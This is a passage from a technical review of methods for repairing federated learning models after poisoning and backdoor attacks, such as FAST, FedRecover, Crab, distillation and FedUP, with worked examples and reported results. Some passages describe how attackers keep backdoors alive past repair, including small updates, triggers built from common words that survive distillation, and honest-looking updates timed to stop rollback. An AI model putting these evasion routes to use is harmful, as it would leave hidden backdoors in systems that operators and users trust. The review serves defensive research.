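The check also can't help if each step subtracts too much. Suppose the attacker sent an update of +18 in round 1 and zeros after that. Its contribution to the model was 6, but after four rounds the honest clients' corrections have reduced that to 1.78, and the model is at 2.57. Subtracting the whole 6 gives −3.43, which is further from 0, so the server rejects the subtraction and keeps the poisoned model. Subtracting about 30% of the contribution would have worked, but the steps in the published descriptions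 remove whole contributions.

The example is simpler than a real network, which has millions of parameters and where honest updates aren't a fixed fraction of the distance to a known optimum. But it shows that the right amount to subtract depends on how much honest clients' updates have counteracted the attacker's, which the server can't calculate from the attacker's updates alone.

### Why the accuracy check can miss a backdoor

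A backdoor hardly changes a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so this accuracy is a poor measure of whether the backdoor has been removed. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* includes measurements of poisoned models before any repair. The table compares their accuracy on clean data with that of a retrained model; all figures are percentages.

| Task | Retrained | After untargeted attack | After backdoor attack | Success rate of that backdoor |
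|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.8 | 70.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| Small photos | 84.5 | 31.3 | 83.9 | 88.2 |
| News articles | 90.3 | 56.8 | 88.6 | 44.2 |

After the untargeted attacks, accuracy could rise by 27 to 53 points, which gives the check a clear signal. After the backdoor attacks, it could rise by at most 1.7 points, and on the digits it could not rise at all, even though the backdoor works almost every time there.

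A second parameter in the worked case shows what can happen. It controls the backdoor, starts at 0 and has no effect on ordinary inputs, so honest clients leave it alone. This time the attacker behaves like an honest client on the ordinary task and sends −0.5 times the current value for the first parameter, but it sends +6 for the second. After four rounds, the first parameter is at 0.25, the same as in the retrained model, and the second is at 8. The server subtracts the attacker's contributions, starting with the latest:

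| Contributions removed | Ordinary parameter | Backdoor parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0 |

The first subtraction moves the ordinary parameter away from its optimum, so accuracy drops and the server stops subtracting. This leaves the backdoor in the model at full strength.

In this case, full subtraction with reweighting would have given 0.25 and 0, exactly matching the retrained model, because the attacker never changed what the honest clients sent. Subtracting everything makes sense when a backdoor doesn't change honest clients' updates, but FAST's stopping rule may end the subtraction too early for this kind of attack.

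An attacker can do both kinds of damage at once. If it sends +6 for both parameters, the ordinary parameter behaves as in the first example. The check therefore stops after three subtractions, leaving a quarter of the backdoor's strength.

Experiments with a related method point the same way. The method of Zhou and colleagues, DPUL, begins by looking for parameters to which the malicious client made unusually large changes, and resets them to earlier values. A threshold $\lambda$ determines how many it resets: a parameter counts as suspicious if the client's change was more than $\lambda$ times as large as the combined change from the others. The test used pretrained image models and non-IID data, and the malicious client taught the model to label photos with a trigger as trucks. On CIFAR-10, the results in per cent were:

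| Threshold $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 75.7 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 80.8 | 36.1 |

An operator who chose the threshold by clean accuracy would pick 10, which leaves more than three times as much of the backdoor as 6 does. The other three datasets in the test showed the same trade-off. The higher threshold resets fewer parameters and, by Zhou and colleagues' own figures, leaves more of the backdoor, although they describe it as stronger removal. The accuracy check did catch the threshold of 1, which had practically destroyed the model. Checking accuracy can therefore show that a repair has gone too far, but not that it has left too much of the backdoor in place.

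If the operator found the attacker because of a particular misclassified input, it could add that input, and others with the same trigger, to the test. The server would then keep subtracting updates until the model classified those inputs correctly, even if accuracy fell slightly. Without a known trigger, the operator could subtract all of the attacker's updates and rely on later training to restore accuracy. That is reasonable if the attacker's updates otherwise looked normal, but the result of −34 shows that it can fail badly after a long attack on the ordinary task.

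### Training on the server's own data

In FAST's final step, according to Jeong and colleagues, the model trains for a few rounds on a small IID dataset. Wu and colleagues also repair the model after subtracting an attacker's updates, but they use unlabelled data and train the model to match the old model's outputs.

The ablation tests of DPUL, which switch parts of the method on and off, suggest what such training can and can't do. Five clients took part, one of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, the results in per cent were:

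| Model | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 86.6 | 74.7 |
| Poisoned, then trained on server data | 87.9 | 46.1 |
| Suspicious parameters reset | 79.7 | 7.2 |
| Full DPUL, including training on server data | 87.7 | 4.2 |

Training on the server's data alone left the backdoor working almost half the time, even though clean accuracy was slightly higher than before. When DPUL removed most of the backdoor first, the same training restored accuracy without reviving the backdoor. This supports FAST's order of subtracting first and training afterwards. But DPUL resets parameters and then rebuilds them with a separate neural network, so its success does not show that plain subtraction would remove as much. If FAST's accuracy check stops the subtraction too early, the final training will probably not remove the rest of the backdoor.

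The server's data must also be clean and resemble the honest clients' data. Liu and colleagues warn that a server working without fresh input from the remaining clients may do less well with complex models or non-IID data. If the benchmark has no examples of a rare disease that only one hospital treats, subtraction might make the model worse at recognising that disease, and the check would not detect this. The final training could then make the model even worse at recognising it by specialising the model in the common diseases.

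A small dataset makes the check unreliable in another way. With 200 test images, each image accounts for half a percentage point of accuracy. If a subtraction affects only a few images, whether the server continues may depend on chance. The server should also use separate images for the check and the final training, since a model tends to do better on images it was trained on.

### What the server has to know and store

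The accuracy of the list of malicious clients limits how well FAST can work. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* that the model is already poisoned by the time the server has enough updates to draw up that list. Delay is also a problem for FAST because honest clients compute more of their updates from a poisoned model.

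A false accusation may do less harm, because the accuracy check gives honest clients some protection. Suppose the server in the first worked case accuses an honest client that contributed −0.90 in round 4. Subtracting that contribution raises the parameter from 5.60 to 6.51, accuracy falls, and the server stops at once. The check would give less protection to a hospital with rare data if the benchmark lacks such data, because removing the hospital's updates might leave measured accuracy unchanged or even raise it.

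Subtracting the newest updates first works well when a client turned malicious partway through training, since the server reaches the malicious updates first and can stop before it removes the honest ones. But if an attacker sends a few honest updates just before the server expels it, subtracting the latest one could lower accuracy and end the procedure before it reaches the malicious updates.

The server also needs a complete record, including which clients took part in each round and the weights it gave them. If it had saved every second round in the worked case, it could have removed only two of the attacker's four contributions, and the parameter would have stayed at 1.60.

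The subtraction also assumes that the server combined the updates by FedAvg, which was the rule used in the tests of FAST listed by Jeong and colleagues. If the server used a median, there is no term $p_m\Delta_m(t)$ to subtract. In the earlier example, where four honest clients returned values from 0.9 to 1.2 and an attacker returned 10, the attacker moved the median only from 1.05 to 1.1. Subtracting a fifth of 10, as if the server had used a plain average, would turn 1.1 into −0.9. An operator who uses a robust rule such as the median would have to recalculate each round's result without the attacker. If the server limits the length of updates before averaging, it has to subtract the shortened version.

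Finally, the server has to see each client's update separately, so FAST in this form is incompatible with secure aggregation.

### Objections from later work

In the FedUP paper, Romandini and colleagues object that storing every update takes too much space and endangers privacy, because someone who obtained the updates could use them to reconstruct parts of the clients' data. They also say that many servers have no suitable extra dataset. Their own method needs no extra data, only the clients' models from the last round before the removal. *FedQUIT* (2024) makes the more basic objection that keeping such histories partly violates the federated learning principle that updates should be short-lived. Linking a history to a particular client may weaken the privacy that the design was meant to provide.

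For phones, these objections are hard to answer. The archive would be enormous, and without lasting identifiers it would also be useless.

The objections are weaker for a group of twenty hospitals. The amount of data may be manageable, and each update already has a known sender. The server already sees the updates during training, so the archive adds the risk of later theft. The operator can reduce that risk by encrypting the archive and deleting it once the model has passed its final checks. An operator who uses FLTrust, MASA or Bant to detect attackers already has a small clean dataset, but that dataset may need more examples, because one that is good enough to judge the direction of an update may be too small to measure small changes in accuracy.

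Romandini and colleagues also rate FAST as unable to remove several clients at once. This limit seems to come from the procedure rather than the formula, because the server can subtract any number of clients' contributions in one step. Removing clients together may even work better. If two attackers pushed a parameter in opposite directions, removing only one of them could lower accuracy and stop the procedure, even though removing both would leave that parameter unharmed.

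*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* makes a different criticism. It argues that methods that treat removal as a numerical rollback often leave some of the malicious influence behind, and the worked backdoor example fits this description. The paper's method, FAUN, needs the attackers' updates from only about the last ten rounds, and the honest clients can correct errors that the subtraction makes.

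According to Jeong and colleagues, the original experiments tested FAST on image classification with IID and non-IID data, using networks that ranged from a very simple one to the standard image models VGG11 and MobileNet. Other researchers have done little testing of it. Romandini and colleagues found no public code for it and left it out of their comparison. The tests of FAUN and DPUL also omit it, although Pengfei Wang co-wrote both the FAST and DPUL papers.

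## Rebuilding the model from the training history

Subtraction removes the attacker's updates but not their effect on the honest clients' updates, which were computed from the poisoned model. This is why subtraction with reweighting gives −5.59 in the one-parameter example, while retraining gives 0.25. *FedTrident* writes this effect as a correction term for each round, but its repair still only subtracts the attacker's averaged contributions. Other methods try to estimate the correction by working out what the honest clients would have sent if the attacker had never taken part.

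FedEraser, the ancestor of these methods, rebuilds the model with help from the clients. The server saves their updates at regular intervals during training. After expelling the attackers, it returns to the initial model and replays the saved rounds. In each round, the honest clients train on the rebuilt model, and the server keeps the direction of each new update but gives it the length of the client's old one, a step called calibration. In the worked case, the parameter would go from 4 to 2.00, −0.33, 2.22 and −0.48. The final value is much better than −5.59, but the parameter keeps overshooting its optimum at 0 because the old lengths come from a run in which the honest clients were counteracting an attack.

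### How FedRecover predicts an update

In *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the server predicts most of the honest clients' updates itself. During the original training, it saves every global model $w_t$ and every client's gradient. In the basic version, each client takes one training step per round, so its update is the gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate $\eta$. After expelling the malicious clients, the server returns to the initial model and repeats all the rounds with the same aggregation rule, ignoring those clients' gradients.

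Let $\hat w_t$ be the rebuilt model in round $t$, and $g_k(w)$ client $k$'s gradient at model $w$. The server needs $g_k(\hat w_t)$ but has saved only $g_k(w_t)$. An integral version of the Cauchy mean value theorem connects the two:

$$g_k(\hat w_t)=g_k(w_t)+H_k(t)\,(\hat w_t-w_t).$$

Here $H_k(t)$ is the client's Hessian, averaged along the straight line from $w_t$ to $\hat w_t$. The equation is exact if the gradient is a smooth function of the model.

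The server can't calculate this Hessian because it doesn't have the client's data. The matrix would also have almost 2.8 trillion entries for a model with 1.66 million parameters. FedRecover instead uses an estimate from L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that infers curvature from past changes. For a few earlier rounds, the server records how far the rebuilt model was from the original one and how much the client's new gradient differed from its saved one. L-BFGS uses these pairs of differences to estimate the product $H_k(t)(\hat w_t-w_t)$ without writing out the matrix. Cao and colleagues used only two pairs per client. In directions the pairs don't cover, the algorithm assumes a single average curvature.

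The worked case shows the calculation. With a learning rate of 1, each honest client's gradient is half the parameter's value.

| Round | Original model | Saved gradient | Rebuilt model | New gradient | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | Honest clients |
| 2 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Honest clients |
| 3 | 5.11 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Prediction |
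| 4 | 5.41 | 2.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Prediction |

In round 2, the models differ by −2.67 and the gradients by −1.33, so the estimated slope is 0.5. The prediction for round 3 is 2.56 + 0.5 × (1.00 − 5.11) = 0.50. After round 4, the rebuilt model is at 0.25, the same as the retrained one, although the honest clients computed gradients in only two of the four rounds. The prediction is exact because the slope is constant in this example. In a neural network the slope varies, and prediction errors can build up from round to round.

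### Limiting the errors

To limit these errors, the server asks the honest clients for exact gradients in some rounds. It does so throughout a warm-up, which lasts 20 rounds in the standard settings and supplies the first pairs for L-BFGS. After that, it uses exact gradients every ten rounds to correct the model and refresh the pairs. It also uses them in the last five rounds, because the model's accuracy can be unstable if training ends on a prediction.

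The server also checks every predicted gradient for abnormally large values, which would do the most harm if they were wrong. If any value exceeds a threshold, the server requests the exact gradient from the client. It sets the threshold so that, in each round, at most one in a million values in the remaining clients' saved gradients exceeds it.

Without these extra requests, the number of rounds in which an honest client has to work is

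$$T_w+T_f+\left\lfloor\frac{T-T_w-T_f}{T_c}\right\rfloor,$$

where $T_w$ is the length of the warm-up, $T_f$ that of the final tuning and $T_c$ the interval between corrections. For 2,000 rounds this gives 20 + 5 + 197 = 222, a saving of 89%. Short training runs benefit less. With the same settings, the saving is 79% for 200 rounds and only 46% for 50.

All of these safeguards matter. The table shows the error rate after an untargeted attack when Cao and colleagues switched off one at a time, in per cent:

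| Version | Digits | Shopping records |
|---|---|---|
| No periodic correction | 37 | 35 |
| No check for abnormal values | 26 | 14 |
| No final tuning | 9 | 18 |
| Complete FedRecover | 7 | 13 |

### How well FedRecover works

The FedRecover experiments used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, shopping records and movement data from phones. Each experiment had 100 clients, or 30 for the movement data, and 20% of them were malicious in the standard setting. Training took 2,000 rounds on the images and 1,000 on the other data. On all four datasets, FedRecover's error rate and backdoor success rate were close to those of full retraining.

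In one test on the digits, 40 of the 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time, even though the server used a trimmed mean. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1% and produced models with an error rate of 7%, but FedRecover needed 88% less work from the clients than full retraining.

The predictions were essential to this result. In another test on digits, the team kept the exact rounds and left out the predictions, which amounts to a much shorter retraining. Each cell shows the error rate, followed in some cases by the backdoor success rate, both in per cent.

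| Server's rule | Untargeted attack, exact rounds only | Untargeted attack, FedRecover | Backdoor, exact rounds only | Backdoor, FedRecover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 52 | 5 | 52 / 18 | 6 / 0 |
| Median | 67 | 8 | 68 / 8 | 10 / 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 61 | 7 | 61 / 15 | 9 / 1 |

Cao and colleagues also tried replaying the honest clients' saved gradients without any correction. With plain averaging, this is the same calculation as subtracting all the attackers' contributions and reweighting the rest. The resulting models were hardly better than random guessing, so the overshoot in the worked case also affects neural networks. Training the poisoned model on clean server data, as in FAST's last step, needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover on the digits. It did much worse when those examples had a different mix of classes from the clients' data.

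FedRecover's advantage depends partly on how much training each client does per round. In the main experiments, each client trained on one small batch of examples per round. When clients trained on 50 batches per round, full retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but over 30 times as much client computation. Clients can train on even more batches, as in McMahan and colleagues' digit experiment, where a client processed 300 per round. An operator whose main problem is slow connections might therefore do better with full retraining.

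FedRecover did worse in later comparisons. In the tests of FAUN in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, it was slower and less accurate than retraining. Jiang and colleagues also found it slower than retraining, at 2.67 seconds per round against 1.47 on digits, and saw frequent extreme values during recovery. The prediction formula assumes that each update is a gradient at a single model, but clients in both sets of tests made five passes over their data per round, so their updates did not fit that assumption. This may explain some of the difference. The running times also include the server's calculations, whereas Cao and colleagues count only the clients' work, which may matter more to a company with a large data centre and millions of phones.

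FedRecover's error rate stayed close to that of retraining when the detector missed up to half of the attackers or wrongly accused up to half of the honest clients. The exception was plain averaging when the detector missed at least 40% of the attackers. However, retraining in these tests included the same missed attackers, and these attackers can also send new malicious updates in FedRecover's exact rounds.

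The training history takes up a lot of space. The server has to save every client's gradients because it doesn't yet know who the attackers are, although FedRecover doesn't use the attackers' gradients. Cao and colleagues needed up to 200 gigabytes, and estimate about 100 terabytes for a small image model with a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds. *PDLRecover* (2025) adapts Hessian-based recovery to decentralised learning and protects the saved models by secret sharing, which splits them into pieces that reveal nothing individually.

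### What FedRecover's guarantee covers

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the rebuilt and the retrained model. It requires plain averaging, a small enough learning rate, the detection of every attacker and predictions that are never off by more than some amount $M$. The error function must also be smooth and strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a curvature of at least $\mu$. If both models start from the same point, their distance after $t$ rounds is at most

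$$\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\eta M,\qquad \rho=\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}.$$

With a small learning rate, this never exceeds roughly $2M/\mu$, so the prediction errors do not build up indefinitely. If the predictions are exact, the two models are identical.

A bowl-shaped loss has only one lowest point, so honest clients who continued training from the poisoned model would also reach it, and the attack's effect would disappear without any special method. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for neural networks, so the evidence that FedRecover removes backdoors comes from the experiments.

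### Fast-FedUL's correction for skew

Fast-FedUL estimates the correction without any help from the clients. Huynh and colleagues track the difference between the retrained and the original model, $D_t=w^r_t-w_t$. For $N$ equally weighted clients, of which client $m$ is malicious, they use

$$D_{t+1}\approx(1+\alpha)D_t+\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k\neq m}\Delta_k(t)-\frac{1}{N}\Delta_m(t).$$

The last two terms amount to subtraction with reweighting. The term $\alpha D_t$ estimates the skew, meaning how differently the honest clients would have responded to the retrained model. The server starts with $D_0=0$, computes $D_t$ round by round and adds the final $D_T$ to the poisoned model.

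In the worked case, the right value of $\alpha$ is −0.5, and the result is exactly 0.25. With −0.4 the result is −0.58, and with 0, which means no correction for skew, it is −5.59. FedRecover estimates a slope for each client from exact gradients, whereas Fast-FedUL uses one value of $\alpha$ for all clients and parameters. The operator has to choose that value without a retrained model to compare against.

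A backdoor makes this choice harder. In the example with a second parameter that controlled a backdoor, honest clients did not change that parameter, so its correct value is 0. With $\alpha=-0.5$, Fast-FedUL would lower it only from 8 to 4.25. If the attacker also damages the ordinary task, no single value of $\alpha$ repairs both parameters.

The same trade-off appears in Huynh and colleagues' experiments on digits, but the increase in backdoor success is tiny. Correcting for skew raised accuracy from 80.5% to 97.4% and backdoor success from 0% to 0.27%. The main comparison used IID data and one malicious client, whose backdoor relied on unusual inputs. Each cell gives accuracy and backdoor success in per cent.

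| Data | Poisoned | Retrained | FedEraser | Fast-FedUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.3 / 73.4 | 98.5 / 0.0 | 97.6 / 0.3 | 97.4 / 0.3 |
| Small photos | 97.7 / 87.2 | 96.4 / 0.1 | 95.9 / 0.5 | 95.5 / 0.6 |
| Medical images | 89.7 / 97.1 | 89.9 / 0.4 | 89.5 / 0.4 | 88.2 / 0.5 |

The abstract of the Fast-FedUL paper gives a backdoor success rate of 0.01%, much lower than the rates in these detailed results. Even so, Fast-FedUL comes close to retraining, and it is about 1,000 times faster because it only adds up stored updates. Huynh and colleagues did not test it against groups of attackers.

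To save space, the server stores only a sample of each round's updates, favouring those largest in magnitude. When Huynh and colleagues picked the sample at random instead, the backdoor still worked 11 to 15% of the time after the repair. An attacker that keeps its updates small might therefore escape much of the correction.

The theorem bounds the distance between the rebuilt model and the retrained model, but the bound contains powers of $1+K$ that grow with the number of rounds. $K$ measures how much a client's update can change when the model changes. If $K$ is 0.1, $(1+K)^{100}$ is almost 14,000, so after a long training run the guarantee may be too loose to be useful.

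### Crab: storing less and going back less far

Crab, a method by Jiang and colleagues, uses FedEraser's calibration but stores and replays fewer updates. The server divides training into stretches in which the loss falls by 10%. From each stretch it keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model's predictions changed most, and from each of those rounds the 70% of clients whose updates best match the direction of the combined update. This leaves 42% of all updates. The formulas for choosing the rounds use the full training data, which the server doesn't have, so an operator would need its own data or figures reported by the clients.

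Choosing clients by how closely their updates agree with the combined update can also favour attackers. In the worked case, the attacker outweighs the two honest clients in every round, so the combined update points in the attacker's direction. The server would rank the attacker first and drop an honest client's update.

Once the operator has identified the malicious clients, the server compares their total influence over the saved rounds with that of the honest clients. It then goes back to the latest saved model for which the attackers' total is at most 30% of the honest clients' total. If the server did not save an attacker's update in some round, it counts the attacker's influence in that round as zero. Jiang and colleagues regard such influence as negligible, but the server may not save a damaging update that points against all the others, because it matches the combined direction poorly.

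Starting from the chosen model, the honest clients train again in every recovery round, and the server rescales their new updates to the lengths of the stored ones. It uses nothing else from the stored updates. Without the rescaling, this would be continued training from a checkpoint.

The tests used 20 clients, of which 10, 25 or 50% were malicious, and 40 rounds of plain averaging on digits, clothing and small photos. When half of the clients planted a backdoor in the digit model, its accuracy fell to 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. The backdoor success rate fell to around 10%, which is close to a clean model's rate because about a tenth of the test images really belonged to the target class.

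Crab needs at most 24 recovery rounds instead of 40. Each round took 0.68 seconds on the digits, compared with 1.47 for retraining, but on the small photos it took 11.64 seconds, compared with 12.14. Rolling back only part of the way saved little, because recovery still started from rounds 5 to 7 with 10% attackers and from rounds 2 or 3 with 50%. Crab was barely faster than retraining in FAUN's tests, but it had to start from scratch in those tests.

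Jiang and colleagues call the recovery "certified" because they prove a limit on the distance between Crab's model and a retrained one. But in the proof both models start from the rollback model, so the certificate doesn't cover malicious influence that the rollback model already contains. The proof limits how far each model can move from that starting point and adds the two distances. This limit grows with the number of rounds, and a similar argument would apply to almost any training run with steps of limited size, so the certificate doesn't show that a backdoor is gone.

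### SlideFU: keeping only the last few rounds

*Defending Federated Learning System from Poisoning Attacks via Efficient Unlearning* (Cai, Gu and Lei, 2025) presents SlideFU, which shortens the history much further, to a sliding window of three rounds by default. If the model's accuracy drops noticeably, the server looks for attackers, expels a fixed share of the least trusted clients and returns to the model at the start of the window. The honest clients then train for one round, and the server calculates the remaining rounds in the window itself.

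For these later rounds, it reuses the direction of each client's update from the one new round and takes only the lengths from the record. In the worked example, an honest client that had already reached the optimum would still appear to push the parameter in the same direction. This matters less over two rounds than it would over 200, which is a good reason to keep the window short. Larger windows slightly improved accuracy after untargeted attacks but not after label flipping.

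Cai and colleagues tested SlideFU on images of digits and clothing with 50 clients, 20% or 40% of them malicious, over 50 rounds. Full retraining gave the best accuracy. SlideFU was about as accurate as FedEraser. Replaying the old updates without correction was only slightly faster than SlideFU and sometimes produced a model worse than the poisoned one.

The tests used random changes to updates, corrupted data and flipped labels as attacks, and measured accuracy rather than backdoor success. A backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged wouldn't trigger the repair. If the operator discovers the backdoor later, the model at the start of the window will already contain it. The theorem has the same gap as Crab's, since it compares two models that start from the beginning of the window. It also assumes that the error of each calibrated update is limited, but whether it is limited is the main thing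 an operator would want to know.

The four methods make different demands on the operator:

| Method | What the server stores | Who must take part again | What the theorem covers | When the estimate can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | All global models and all clients' updates | Honest clients, in about 11% of 2,000 rounds | Distance to the retrained model, if the error function is bowl-shaped and every attacker is known | Many local steps per round; too few exact rounds |
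| Fast-FedUL | A sample of each round's updates, mostly long ones | Nobody | Distance to the retrained model, but the limit can grow exponentially | One correction factor doesn't suit all parameters; the attacker's updates are missing from the sample |
| Crab | Selected models and about 42% of updates | Honest clients, in every recovery round | Distance to a model retrained from the same rollback point | The rollback model is already poisoned; the selection favours attackers |
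| SlideFU | The last three rounds | Honest clients, for one round | Distance to a model retrained from the start of the window, if calibration errors are limited | The attack began before the window or doesn't reduce accuracy |

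## Repairing the final model without replaying training

FedRecover, Crab and SlideFU return to an earlier model and rebuild from there. An operator can instead keep the final model, change the parameters that the attackers influenced most and then restore the lost accuracy. FAST subtracts the attackers' influence, checks the model's accuracy and trains it on a small benchmark dataset. Four other methods find the malicious influence in different ways, and some need neither a full history nor data on the server.

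### Subtraction followed by distillation

Wu and colleagues subtract all of the attacker's updates at once, without an accuracy check. For $N$ equally weighted clients, of which client $m$ is malicious, the new model is

$$u = w_T-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \Delta_m(t).$$

Plain subtraction treats the attacker as a client that took part in every round but always sent zeros. Wu and colleagues decided against reweighting because it also magnifies the errors in the honest clients' updates. In the one-parameter example, plain subtraction gave −2.40 and reweighting gave −5.59.

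Since the formula uses only the sum of the attacker's updates, the server can keep one running total per client. For 20 hospitals and a model with 1.66 million parameters, these totals take up about 133 megabytes, however long training lasts. Storing every update from 500 rounds would take 66 gigabytes. But the server can't separate a total into its individual updates, so if a client was honest for 400 rounds and malicious for 100, subtracting its total removes the honest updates too.

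To restore accuracy, the server uses knowledge distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Here the poisoned model is the teacher and the model after subtraction is the student. The server runs both on the same unlabelled examples and adjusts the student to reduce

$$\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\sigma(z/\tau),\,\sigma(z^u/\tau)\bigr),$$

where $z$ and $z^u$ are the teacher's and the student's raw scores for the classes, and $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more even. If the teacher's scores for car, truck and bird are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2% at $\tau=1$, but 51%, 31% and 19% at $\tau=4$. The student then learns not only that the photo shows a car but also that it looks more like a truck than a bird.

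In the main tests, one of ten clients planted a backdoor and took part in every round. The clients had IID data, and the server had unlabelled data from the same source, with as many examples as one client had. Each cell shows clean accuracy and backdoor success in per cent.

| Task | Poisoned | Retrained | After subtraction | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.9 / 98.9 | 98.7 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.1 | 98.7 / 0.3 |
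| Small photos (VGG16 network) | 84.1 / 96.2 | 84.3 / 3.8 | 32.9 / 0.0 | 84.8 / 2.2 |
| Traffic signs | 99.7 / 96.0 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 0.0 |
| Film reviews | 92.4 / 100 | 92.4 / 8.9 | 91.6 / 5.6 | 92.9 / 7.5 |

Wu and colleagues say that subtracting the attacker's updates is certain to remove the backdoor, because only those updates could have introduced it. That overlooks the honest updates computed from poisoned models, although a backdoor gives honest clients little reason to change their updates. Backdoor success rates of zero after subtraction are also weak evidence where the model hardly works, as with the traffic signs. The results after distillation are much more convincing, because the models are accurate again and the backdoors still fail.

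When the honest clients continued training the poisoned model, the backdoors still worked 76 to 100% of the time. Training the model after subtraction worked about as well as distillation. The main advantage of distillation is therefore that no client has to take part.

Distillation requires a teacher that is accurate on ordinary inputs, which a backdoored model usually is but a model damaged by an untargeted attack is not. In the FAUN tests, an untargeted attack reduced accuracy on small photos to 31%, and a student trained to imitate this model would learn its mistakes.

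Wu and colleagues also tested their method with four attackers on the digits. In one test, each attacker planted a different part of a larger trigger. Removing one attacker disabled its part, but the complete trigger still worked until the server removed at least two. In another test, the attackers had separate triggers and different target digits. Subtracting one attacker's updates did not weaken the other three backdoors, but the distillation that followed reduced their success to a low level. Distillation may therefore also help against attackers that the operator has not found.

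### Why the backdoor need not pass to the student

If none of the server's examples contains the trigger, the student never trains on the teacher's response to it. The student learns to classify ordinary cars, but its training data includes no car with the trigger, which the teacher would label a bird.

Wu and colleagues tested distillation without the subtraction by training a student with random initial parameters to imitate the poisoned teacher. The backdoor succeeded 0.2% to 15% of the time in the student, compared with 87% to 100% in the teacher. However, the student's accuracy was up to ten percentage points lower than the teacher's, which is a good reason to start from the model after subtraction instead.

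De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that earlier backdoors in language models mostly do not pass to students either, because their trigger words rarely occur in ordinary text. They then built a trigger from several words that are each common in distillation data. Training on these words one at a time is enough for the student to pick up the backdoor.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack with images. The attacker looks for patterns that are already common in clean data and changes only the labels of images that contain them. The attack's success rate stayed above 96% after distillation on clean data. Neither study tested whether distillation after subtraction might still remove such a backdoor. But if the trigger is common in clean data, the operator has to rely on the subtraction alone.

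Wu and colleagues added trigger images to the server's data in the digit task, and the repaired model stayed clean as long as these images made up less than 10% of the data. Natural triggers are often rarer than that. Among 6,000 images, they count only 21 cars with a striped pattern, which an earlier attack used as a trigger. The server still has to control where its data come from, because *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) showed that manipulated images can plant a backdoor in a student even when the teacher is clean.

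Other teams got worse results with distillation. *NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) used subtraction with distillation as a baseline for removing an honest client. On small photos in ten classes, its accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 82.3% for retraining. On photos in 100 classes, it was 47.3%, compared with 54.3% for retraining. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, backdoor success rose again during parts of the distillation. They suspect that honest clients' contributions contain traces of the removed client, which the teacher can pass on.

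### FedUP: setting contested weights to zero

FedUP, the pruning method by Romandini and colleagues, needs no data on the server and only the models from the last round before the repair. (Another *FedUP* (2026) is an unrelated method that uses plug-in filters.) The server proceeds as follows:

1. It averages the models that the malicious clients returned in the last round, and separately averages those of the honest clients.
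2. For each weight, it squares the difference between the two averages.
3. It multiplies the result by the weight's value in the previous global model, because large weights usually influence the network's answers more.
4. In each layer, it selects the weights with the highest scores.
5. It sets these weights to zero in the honest clients' average model, but only in convolutional and fully connected layers.
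6. The honest clients train the model for a few more rounds, during which the zeroed weights can take on new values.

The idea is that honest and malicious clients agree on the weights that serve both, so those weights hardly change late in training. Weights that the two groups keep pushing in different directions are more likely to serve the attack.

#### The sign of the weight

The printed algorithm gives weight $j$ the score

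$$s_j=(m_j-b_j)^2\,w_j,$$

where $m_j$ and $b_j$ are its average values in the malicious and the honest models and $w_j$ is its previous global value. The description in words refers to weights of the highest magnitude, but the formula uses the signed value. A negative weight therefore gets a negative score, and the greater the conflict over it, the lower it ranks. An invented example with three weights shows the difference:

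| Previous global value | Malicious average | Honest average | Printed score | Score with absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.128 | 0.128 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

If the server prunes one weight, the printed formula selects the first, although the second is larger in magnitude and more contested. Networks usually have many negative weights, so a literal implementation would spare much of the model from pruning. The printed algorithm probably omits the absolute value by mistake, and an operator should use $|w_j|$.

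#### How many weights to prune

Pruning too few weights leaves the attack in place, and pruning too many damages the model. Romandini and colleagues prune more when the clients' data are similar, because malicious weights are then easier to tell apart and lost accuracy returns faster. They measure the cosine similarity between the last layers of the clients' models and rescale it so that 0.5 becomes $z=0$ and 1 becomes $z=1$. The share to prune is

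$$P=(0.15-0.01)\,z^5+0.01.$$

For non-IID data, the measured similarity was 0.89, so $z=0.78$ and the formula gives 5.0%, which matches the paper. For IID data, the similarity was 0.99, so $z=0.98$ and the formula gives $0.14\times0.98^5+0.01$, or about 13.7%. The paper reports about 10%, which would require a $z$ of about 0.92.

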